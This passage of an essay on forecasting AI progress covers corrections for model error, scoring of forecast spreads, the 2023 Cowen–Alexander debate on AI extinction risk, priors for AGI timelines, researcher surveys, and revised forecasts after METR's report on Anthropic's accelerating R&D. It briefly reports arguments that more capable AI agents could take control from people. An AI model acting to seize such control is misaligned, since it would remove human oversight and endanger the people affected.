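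### When the forecasting model itself may be wrong

A very small probability from a forecasting model needs particular care, because the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger than the probability it gives. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

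Suppose a trend model gives a 1% chance that an AI system will complete a certain research project by next year. A forecaster is 90% confident that the model is right, and thinks the chance is 20% if it is wrong. Her overall probability is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1, or 2.9%. About two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

Ord and colleagues use a more extreme example. A report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed. If the reader gives the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance when the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

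"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating how far to trust an argument by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. For a time-horizon forecast, the theory might be that human working time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. The model might be an exponential trend fitted to particular years, and the calculations include the code that fits the curves. If the forecaster gives the theory a 95% chance of being adequate, the model 96% if the theory is adequate, and the calculations 99%, her trust in the whole argument is about 90%. METR's curve-fitting mistake shows that calculations can be wrong even in a widely read analysis, although the damage in that case was modest.

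The 20% is the weakest number in the example because it is the forecaster's estimate of what she would believe without her model. If she replaces it with 5%, the answer is 1.4%, and with 50% it is 5.9%. But with 90% trust in the model, the answer must lie between 0.9% and 10.9% whatever number she chooses, so she cannot use a 10% doubt about the model to argue that the event is likely.

The correction can also lower a probability. If a trend model gives a 99% chance that a system will reach a one-month horizon by some date, and the forecaster would give 40% if the model were wrong, then a forecaster with 90% trust in the model would lower the forecast to 93.1%. The correction often makes little difference to moderate probabilities. With the same trust in the model, 15% becomes 15.5% if the alternative is 20%.

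This formula is another way of averaging over models, so the warning about counting the same doubt twice applies here too. If the forecaster applied the same correction again to the 2.9%, she would get 4.6% without having learned anything new.

### The cost of a forecast that is too wide or too narrow

A forecaster who is unsure of her spread might ask which error is worse. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and she has the centre right but makes her standard deviation *k* times the true one. Compared with a perfect forecast, her average loss under the logarithmic score is

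ln *k* + 1/(2*k*²) − 1/2

The loss is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The first term increases the loss as the forecast spreads probability more thinly. The second is the penalty for outcomes far from the centre, which grows quickly when the forecast is too narrow.

| Size of the error | Loss if too wide | Loss if too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.13 nats | 0.22 nats |
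| Factor of 2 | 0.32 nats | 0.81 nats |
| Factor of 3 | 0.65 nats | 2.90 nats |

Making the spread twice as wide as it should be produces a loss of 0.32 nats, which means that the forecaster typically gave the actual outcome 73% of the probability density that a perfect forecast would have given it. Making the spread half as wide as it should be produces a loss of 0.81 nats, which lowers that figure to 45%. The second loss is about two and a half times the first.

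This supports leaning slightly wide when the right spread is unknown. If the forecaster thinks the true standard deviation is equally likely to be one doubling or two, the bell curve with the best expected logarithmic score has a standard deviation of 1.58, a little above the midpoint of 1.5. Its variance is the average of the two possible variances, which follows from the law of total variance when the models share the same mean. That width already accounts for her doubt about the spread, and doubling it for safety would lower her score by 0.32 nats on average. If she knows the centre is too low, she should move it rather than widen the curve.

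The preference for wide forecasts also depends on the scoring rule. Under the continuous ranked probability score, a spread twice as wide as it should be worsens the average score by 16%, while a spread half as wide worsens it by 8%. The logarithmic score suits a planner for whom an outcome she considered almost impossible would be disastrous. A planner whose losses grow steadily with the size of the error has less reason to prefer a wide forecast.

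## Whether not knowing the limits is a reason to expect more, less or neither

Widening a forecast does not change its central estimate. But when people hear that nobody knows the limits of AI, many change that estimate as well. Some decide that the most dramatic outcomes are unlikely, and others start to expect them.

The best-known argument about this took place in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was about whether AI might wipe out humanity rather than how capable AI will become, but people draw the same inferences about capability.

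### Ignorance as reassurance

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in his essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology. His examples are fire, fossil fuels and the printing press. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thinks that people who argue about the future at length talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could collapse than how it could hold together.

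The rest of Cowen's case is about what to do. He says that Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change, which is ending whatever happens with AI. In his view, halting AI would therefore also be a gamble, and it would mean giving up large benefits, including help with other threats to humanity. He doubts that countries could agree on a halt, and he would prefer the United States to stay ahead of China. He supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

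In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accuses Cowen of moving from "we can't predict anything about this" to "it'll be fine". He considers three ways to defend the inference and rejects each one, testing them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

One argument is that things hardly ever kill all of humanity, so the probability should stay very low until someone makes a strong case for raising it. Alexander replies that nobody has a record of alien starships, or of AI systems more intelligent than people, from which to take a base rate. Someone could count about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, find that none of them killed everyone, and put the risk near 0%. Someone else could count about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species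 succeeded an older one, say that the older one died out every time, and put the risk near 100%. A forecaster therefore has to argue for the comparison she uses.

The second is that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists or long dead, and if there are a hundred such stories, each might seem to deserve a probability of 1%. But anyone could push the risk below half a percent by inventing another hundred harmless stories. The third is that a claim without proof deserves a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was "no evidence" of the virus spreading between people.

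Cowen is right that detailed scenarios are unlikely, but a broad outcome can still be likely if it occurs in many of them. Suppose a forecaster lists a hundred detailed ways the next five years could go and gives each a 1% chance. If AI systems complete month-long projects in 60 of them, the chance of that outcome is 60%.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in his reply to Cowen. He thinks that once AI systems are much more intelligent than people and can copy themselves, most possible outcomes are terrible, so he doesn't treat extinction as one narrow scenario among many. He bases this partly on a mechanism that readers can examine, in which more capable agents take control from less capable ones. Elsewhere he suggests that a true agnostic should consider most possible arrangements of matter, few of which contain anything people value. That argument is no better than counting stories about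 aliens, because it weights every arrangement equally without giving a reason.

Alexander's summary is also a little unfair to Cowen, who never says that extinction is impossible and whose case for going ahead doesn't rest only on ignorance. Mowshowitz answers the rest of that case with Cowen's own comparison to boarding a plane that may not land safely. Mowshowitz says that if he had to board some plane eventually, he would work on air safety first. Still, a pause could be more dangerous than continuing, and Cowen is entitled to argue that it would be. But he can't compare the two risks without some view of how likely each course is to go wrong. He evidently has one, since he makes a long-term prediction about a radical technology when he writes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

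*AI risks* (2023), a blog post dated 30 March, links to a direct reply from Cowen to Alexander. In April, on Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen addressed the burden of proof by asking for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. He said he had found none. He argued that if the risk were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, but he granted that the lack of a paper doesn't make the claims wrong. In May, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) publicised an interview in which he again said that the worriers needed a more convincing case.

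This is a better argument than the one from unpredictability, because not finding something one would expect to find is evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how strongly one expected to find it. Suppose a reader starts with Alexander's own 33% estimate of the risk, and thinks such a paper had a 30% chance of existing by 2023 if the worriers were right and a 10% chance if they were wrong. Finding no paper should lower her estimate to 28%. Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, gave a reason to keep the adjustment small. He agreed that his field had not tried hard enough to write formal papers, which would explain the gap whether or not the risk was real. He also doubted that a formal model would help much, since most people who found the danger credible would want more research whether they put it at 10% or 90%.

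Some people use the same reasoning in policy debates, arguing that because AI's future is uncertain, governments should not try to regulate it comprehensively. Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, replies that this is a good objection to rules for particular uses of AI, since nobody knows what the uses will be. But the people he sides with want rules that guard against the uncertainty itself, and for them uncertainty is a reason to regulate.

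### Ignorance as alarm

The opposite mistake starts from the fact that nobody can exclude a very high capability limit. A planner prepares for one and, after spending money on it, starts saying she expects very capable systems.

Preparing for a loss may be sensible even when a forecaster thinks it is unlikely. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 2%. A forecaster who puts that chance at 5% can therefore buy the safeguard and still expect the loss never to happen.

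Being unable to rule out rapid progress is not a reason to expect it. Nobody can rule out a stall next year either, and a forecaster cannot expect both. Being unable to rule out high limits does matter to a forecaster who had given them no chance, but how much probability she should now give them depends on what else she knows about the path from month-long projects to year-long ones.

Ignorance can make an outcome more likely when the outcome depends on what people know. In the comments on Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), one reader explains that being unable to predict how AI will develop makes them more pessimistic about its safety, because developers will struggle to control a system if they can't tell when it will understand its own situation. This inference is sound for accidents, since a company that doesn't know what its model can do is more likely to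 release it with the wrong safeguards. The company's ignorance doesn't make the model more capable, however.

Doubt about a forecasting model moves a forecast towards what the forecaster would believe without it, which may be higher or lower. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* uses this point sceptically, arguing that the chance of an error in the reasoning can outweigh a speculative conclusion. Another reader of Ngo's post applies it in the other direction, arguing that model uncertainty is no comfort to someone whose starting view was already bleak. Both are correct, so "my model may be wrong" is a reason to expect less only for a forecaster whose model predicts more than she would have guessed without it.

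### Tests understate ability and overstate usefulness

One argument for expecting more is that test results are usually a lower bound on what a system can do, so a forecaster's estimate should be higher. The argument for expecting less is that test tasks are cleaner than real work, so a system that does well on them may do less well in a job.

Both arguments can be right because they answer different questions. Suppose months of expert effort would double the time horizon that evaluators measured, but the horizon on ordinary office work is a quarter of the measured one. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecaster asking what a well-funded criminal group could do should move her dates four months earlier, while one asking when ordinary firms will benefit should move hers eight months later. Their dates will be a year apart even if they agree about the system.

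Someone predicting METR's next published figure should make neither correction. METR's earlier figures have the same faults, so a trend fitted to them already reflects both, unless evaluators begin to improve at elicitation faster than they have in the past.

A minimum gives forecasters information about the present system, but how much it should change a forecast depends on what the forecast was before. Suppose two forecasters each use a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. Before the test, one has a median of 10 hours for a system's horizon and the other has 40. They then learn for certain that the horizon is at least 16 hours, and nothing else. The first must discard three-quarters of her distribution, and her median rises to about 22 hours. The second discards only 9%, and her median rises to about 43. If either forecaster raised her estimate again because "the true figure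 could be much higher", she would be counting the test twice, since her new distribution already includes everything above 16 hours.

### Why "no idea" does not give a number

A forecaster who knows nothing should perhaps start from a neutral distribution and update it on evidence, but the traditional rule for finding one fails here because there is more than one way to list the possibilities. That rule, the principle of indifference, gives equal probability to possibilities that she has no reason to tell apart.

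Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI will reach a given level of capability between 1 and 100 years from now, and has no other information. She could treat every year as equally likely (a uniform distribution). She could also treat every doubling of the wait as equally likely (a log-uniform distribution), so that a wait of 2 to 4 years has the same chance as one of 20 to 40. Or she could start from the speed of progress. If progress is steady, AI will cover between 1% and 100% of the distance from today's level each year, and she could treat every value in that range as equally likely.

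| What she treats as equally likely | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 4% | 9% | 49% | 50.5 years |
| Every doubling of the wait | 35% | 50% | 85% | 10 years |
| Every speed | 81% | 91% | 99% | 2 years |

The chance of reaching the level within ten years is 9%, 50% or 91%, and the differences don't come from anything she has learned about AI. The figures also depend on the ends of the range. If she allows waits of up to 1,000 years, the first two fall to 1% and 33%. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will never reach the level, every probability in the table falls by a fifth.

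Alexander runs into this difficulty when he says that a person with total uncertainty about a statement, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", should give it 50%. That is reasonable for a single meaningless sentence, but a forecaster who knows nothing about when AI will first complete a month-long project can't give 50% each to 2027, 2028 and 2029, because it can first happen in only one of those years. She has to choose which statement gets the 50%, and Alexander had just objected to Cowen's apparent counting of scenarios for much the same reason.

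Tom Davidson tried to choose a starting distribution on better grounds in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He used a little information about AI research, such as when it began and how fast it had grown, and deliberately ignored how capable current systems were.

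In the simplest version, every year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson starts the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most historians treat as the beginning of the field. Each year without AGI is then mild evidence that the task is hard. If *f* is the chance of success that a forecaster would have given to the first year, and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

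*m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

A forecaster who treats every possible success rate as equally likely gets *f* = 1/2. Davidson rejects this because it implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI an even chance of arriving within a year. He instead looks at how often researchers have achieved other ambitious goals that a serious field was pursuing, and how often technologies of similar importance have appeared. He estimates that *f* is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300.

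If 70 years have passed without AGI, the formula gives these chances for the next ten:

| Chance given to the first year | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also defines trials by growth in the number of researchers and in the computing power used to train AI systems. Both have grown quickly, so each year counts as more trials, which raises the probability. Combining these definitions, his central estimate is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and plausible assumptions give a range of 1% to 18%.

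Davidson's method gives a much narrower range than 9% to 91%, and readers can inspect every step. The remaining spread comes from judgements about which past projects resemble AGI, and Alexander's two ways of counting show how much such judgements can matter. A larger limitation is that the method deliberately ignores direct evidence about what AI systems can do, and by late 2026 there is a great deal of it. Davidson's figure is best used as a fallback in case a forecaster's trend model is wrong, rather than as the whole forecast.

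### Whether to state a number at all

If ignorance doesn't determine a probability, one response is to stop giving probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend this response for human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases and no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events that have never happened. In one forecasting tournament they cite, the estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100. They conclude that governments should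 not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

The argument is strong for forecasts of extinction but much weaker for forecasts of capability, because evaluators publish new time horizons several times a year, which lets forecasters build up a record and gives them a trend to extrapolate. Forecasts of whether current methods will ever produce a system that can run a research programme by itself fall somewhere in between, since nobody will be able to score them for years.

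Refusing to give a number also causes problems. Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility", and Alexander complained that this could mean 33%, 5% or 1%. A reader can't tell whether Cowen disagrees with a forecaster who says 5%, and no later event could count against his forecast.

Ngo thinks that part of the dispute arises because people follow two different conventions when they state probabilities. Under the "inside view" convention, a speaker reports what her own model of the world implies. Under the "Knightian" convention, she first adjusts for flaws and gaps in the model that she can't identify. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about uncertainty that people can't express as odds. When someone says "90%" under the first convention, a listener who follows the second hears a claim to predict the future with incredible accuracy. They then argue about whether anyone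 can know such things, and never discuss the reasons for the 90%.

Some of the gaps Ngo has in mind are in the question itself. If someone had been asked 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023, they could have considered every science they knew of and still not thought of computer science. Ngo suggests that the best way to report a forecast is in three parts, along the lines of "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". A forecaster estimates the third part from how long she has studied the subject and how many of her predictions have succeeded, because she can't tell from her model of the subject what it leaves out.

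In practice, Ngo says, people add the third part to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof. Suppose a forecaster believes it is 45% likely that AI systems will complete month-long projects by a certain date, 25% likely that they won't, and 30% likely that her way of thinking about the question is mistaken. She reports 45% if she thinks the optimists have to prove their case, and 75% if she thinks the sceptics do. A reader who saw only those two figures would think they reflected a large disagreement about AI. Ngo calls the practice unprincipled. He recommends that people describe their models, for example by saying that they see few plausible ways for progress to stop, and let listeners make their own adjustment.

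That helps a conversation, but a planner still has to act on something. A commenter on Ngo's post also doubts that the disagreement with Cowen was mainly a misunderstanding, because Cowen rejects this whole way of reasoning about AI, whatever number it produces.

A forecaster can also give a range of probabilities. In *Should you go with your best guess*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that it can often be rational to have indeterminate degrees of belief, with no single correct value. A forecaster might say that the chance of a dangerous capability within two years is between 10% and 50%, and that she has no grounds for picking a figure inside that range. This differs from the 80% intervals in earlier sections, which are ranges of outcomes with a definite probability.

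Suppose the capability would cause a $10 million loss without a safeguard. If the safeguard costs $500,000, it is worth buying at any probability above 5%, so every value in her range supports buying it. If it costs $6 million, no value in her range does. If it costs $3 million, the break-even probability is 30%, and only some values in her range support buying it. She must still decide, and if she cares only about expected cost and doesn't buy it, she is acting as if the probability were below 30%. This is the standard reply to people who refuse to give a number, and it is correct but incomplete.

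DiGiovanni would answer that acting is different from believing. He separates degrees of belief from the betting odds a person would accept, so someone who is forced to choose may do so without having believed 25% all along. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects to an earlier step in his argument, where he relies on the feeling that any precise number would be arbitrary. It argues that not knowing how to find the right number doesn't show that there isn't one. A range has the same problem, since a forecaster who can't justify 30% over 28% will also struggle to justify a lower end of 10% over 8%. Some decision rules don't use probabilities, but a planner who adopts such a rule has still chosen which futures will influence her decision.

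Forecasters can give a single number and still convey much of what a range is meant to convey. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts/terms* separates a forecaster's best estimate from its resilience, which is how well the estimate would hold up against new information. "30%, and one good test would probably move me to either 10% or 50%" is more useful to the planner with the $3 million safeguard than "between 10% and 50%", because she can see from it that the test is worth paying for. The prospect of such a large revision is not itself a reason to raise or lower the forecast now. If the two results are equally likely, their average is 30%, which is the current estimate. If the forecaster thought the 50% result was more likely, today's estimate should already be higher than 30%.

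## How predicted dates for human-level AI have moved

Nobody can yet score a forecast that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but readers can check whether such forecasts are consistent with one another and whether forecasters revise them sensibly.

### Ninety-five old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied 257 published statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950. They could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them. Where a predictor had given a range or a loose remark, they converted it into a single median date.

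Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive differed by decades. As a group, these predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from old predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often said that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time for their own old age, and found no support for it.

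The study gives readers little reason to trust a date just because an expert chose it. It doesn't show that today's dates are wrong, because if human-level AI arrives, anyone who said "20 years" two decades before will have been right. The sample is also skewed towards people who wanted to make a public prediction. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has since found that dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those from voluntary public statements.

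### What AI researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts puts the same questions to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Each respondent gives a few probabilities or dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. The table gives the medians of the averaged curves.

| When asked | Machines better than people at every task | Years away | All occupations automatable |
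|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | |

The median answer to the first question was 2061 in a 2016 survey, so it barely moved over the next six years and then became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. AI Impacts published the 2042 figure in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered.

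The two questions should have nearly the same answer. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. If anything, the occupations should come first. But in 2023 the median forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. That can't be the reason, because respondents to both questions were told to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

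AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so few if any respondents contradicted themselves. The gap comes from what each question made people think about. Those asked about labour had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. It may be easier to imagine a machine that does "every task" than one that replaces every surgeon. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a survey question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

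A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume researchers would still say 2042 if asked differently. The change between surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves, since AI Impacts kept the wording the same and both medians moved earlier in 2023.

### A group that revised in both directions

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. At the end of 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. The main reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In April 2026 it moved its dates earlier.

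In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their forecasts as slightly shorter by August. They were predicting when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
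| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In the simplest model in the August update, changing one estimate moves the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder by six months. The model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The model assumes that the gain over unaided work, which is the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. That gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. At 3.5 months, which the update derives by adjusting the trend in Anthropic's staff surveys, it arrives in November 2027.

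Lifland and colleagues also anchored their full model in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the team saw as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust.

Less than three months later they made a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They reach this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement that thezvi quotes.

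The November forecast is for a different milestone than the August table, so comparing Kokotajlo's "November 2027" with the new "2027" would wrongly suggest that his prediction hardly changed.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic is the biggest single stated reason for the revision. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

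thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

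The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were understated, the true acceleration is probably nearer 1.4.

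Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and redacted most of the key evidence. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. thezvi notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates.

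Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Publishing them might not have settled the matter, because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

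A forecaster who wasn't there should treat "about twice" as the judgement of a well-placed and fairly independent observer, with a range from a modest change to a dramatic one. Lifland and colleagues work mostly from the middle of that range. They infer that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and keep only the runs of their model that match this figure. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, so the new date comes from a small, unusual set of runs from a model that had just made a bad prediction.

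The forecasters recognise this, and they also tried simpler extrapolations that don't depend on the full model. Most of these gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Those dates support the revision better than February 2027 does, though several of the extrapolations also start from Anthropic's data. thezvi looked at the same evidence and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

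### Forecasters with much later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies with experts and superforecasters, surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median predicted date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

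The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the other 20%. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and would put it at 50% only for a date some years later.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, predicted dates were moving later up to July 2026. Sarma and colleagues write that its forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. On 26 July 2026, the community's predicted date was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must pass a robotics test, and August 2028 for a weaker system that doesn't have to.

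Definitions explain some of the gap between 2028 and 2050, since the weaker Metaculus question asks for a system that passes a short list of tests. They can't explain the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. In November, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They describe this AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's definition. Their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the panel answered before METR's report, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years. The two groups disagree about how AI progress works, particularly whether AI that speeds up AI research will keep doing so until it can replace the researchers.

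### When a revision should have come earlier

A coherent forecaster's current probability for a fixed event equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one. If she expects her probability to rise on average, she should raise it now.

Suppose a forecaster, before METR's report, would have given a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if METR confirmed a large acceleration, and 15% if it didn't. If she thought the two results equally likely, her forecast should already have been 37.5%. If she said 20%, she was implying only a one-in-nine chance of confirmation.

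thezvi makes a complaint of this kind about the November revisions. He asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, he notes, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In his view, many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update.

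He may be right that AI Futures had given the companies' statements too little weight. But that is a complaint about accuracy, and the group's revision could still be coherent, because their model had given such an acceleration a very low probability. They also learned something from METR, whose staff had not expected a substantial acceleration and had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate one. The public evidence was also worse than the private evidence. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

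The rule about revisions applies to probabilities, but people often misapply it to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. Her median is always about 13.5 years away. She can be 95% confident that her median date will be a year later when she forecasts again next year, and still be coherent, because the 5% chance that AI arrives within the year, far ahead of her median date, balances the 95% chance of a small delay. So a forecast that is "always 20 years away" isn't by itself evidence of bad reasoning, although a forecaster who never revises her estimate of the yearly chance is probably ignoring evidence.

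### What repeated shifts in one direction prove

The AI Impacts median has moved earlier three times in a row since 2016. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that researchers react too slowly to news. Sarma and colleagues argue that the evidence is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. But the people behind these forecasts all saw the same events, such as the release of ChatGPT, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

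A better test is whether a reader could have predicted each revision from the one before. Repeating the 13-year shift of 2023 would have put the next survey's median at 2034, but it was 2042. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later at the end of 2025, then moved them earlier. Metaculus moved later while the AI Futures Project was moving earlier. These are only a few cases, but they don't support the habit of subtracting a few years from a published date because "the forecasts always get shorter".

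Reversals don't prove incoherence either, but there is a limit on how much movement a coherent forecaster should expect. If she starts at probability *p* and updates until the question is settled, the squares of all her changes add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for a starting probability of 20%. A single move from 20% to 55% adds about 0.12 to that sum. One such move is unremarkable, but a forecaster who regularly makes moves that large and then reverses them is reacting too strongly to each piece of news.

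### Whether the distributions were wide enough

The median date in a forecast can move by several years while the probability of reaching human-level AI by a given year changes much less. In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 40% by 2042. When the median moved to 2042 in the next survey, the probability by that year therefore rose by only about ten percentage points, and the new median was well within the 2023 distribution.

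Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years, but his forecast changed much more than that suggests. A smooth curve through his August dates gives about a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to achieve, so he presumably gave it no more than a 20% chance by that date, but by November he thought it more likely than not. If a coherent forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, the chance that she will later reach 50% or more is at most 40%, because otherwise the average of her later probabilities would be above 20%. Lifland's revision was therefore large but consistent with his August distribution.

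If the 1.7 figure is right, the group's forecast of the acceleration itself was too narrow. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave that outcome less than a 4% chance, so it would be a clear miss for an 80% or 90% interval. But METR's range goes down to 1.3, and at that value the part due to AI would be smaller still, an outcome to which the August model would have assigned a much higher probability. The size of the miss therefore depends on an estimate that outsiders can only partly check.

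## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Researchers can score short-range forecasts, such as those of benchmark scores and company revenue, within a few years. Most of those scored since 2021 underestimated AI test results and revenue. Many of the forecasts that were too high were about jobs, public opinion and other effects outside the laboratory, and the heads of AI companies made some of the boldest.

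### A tournament held before ChatGPT

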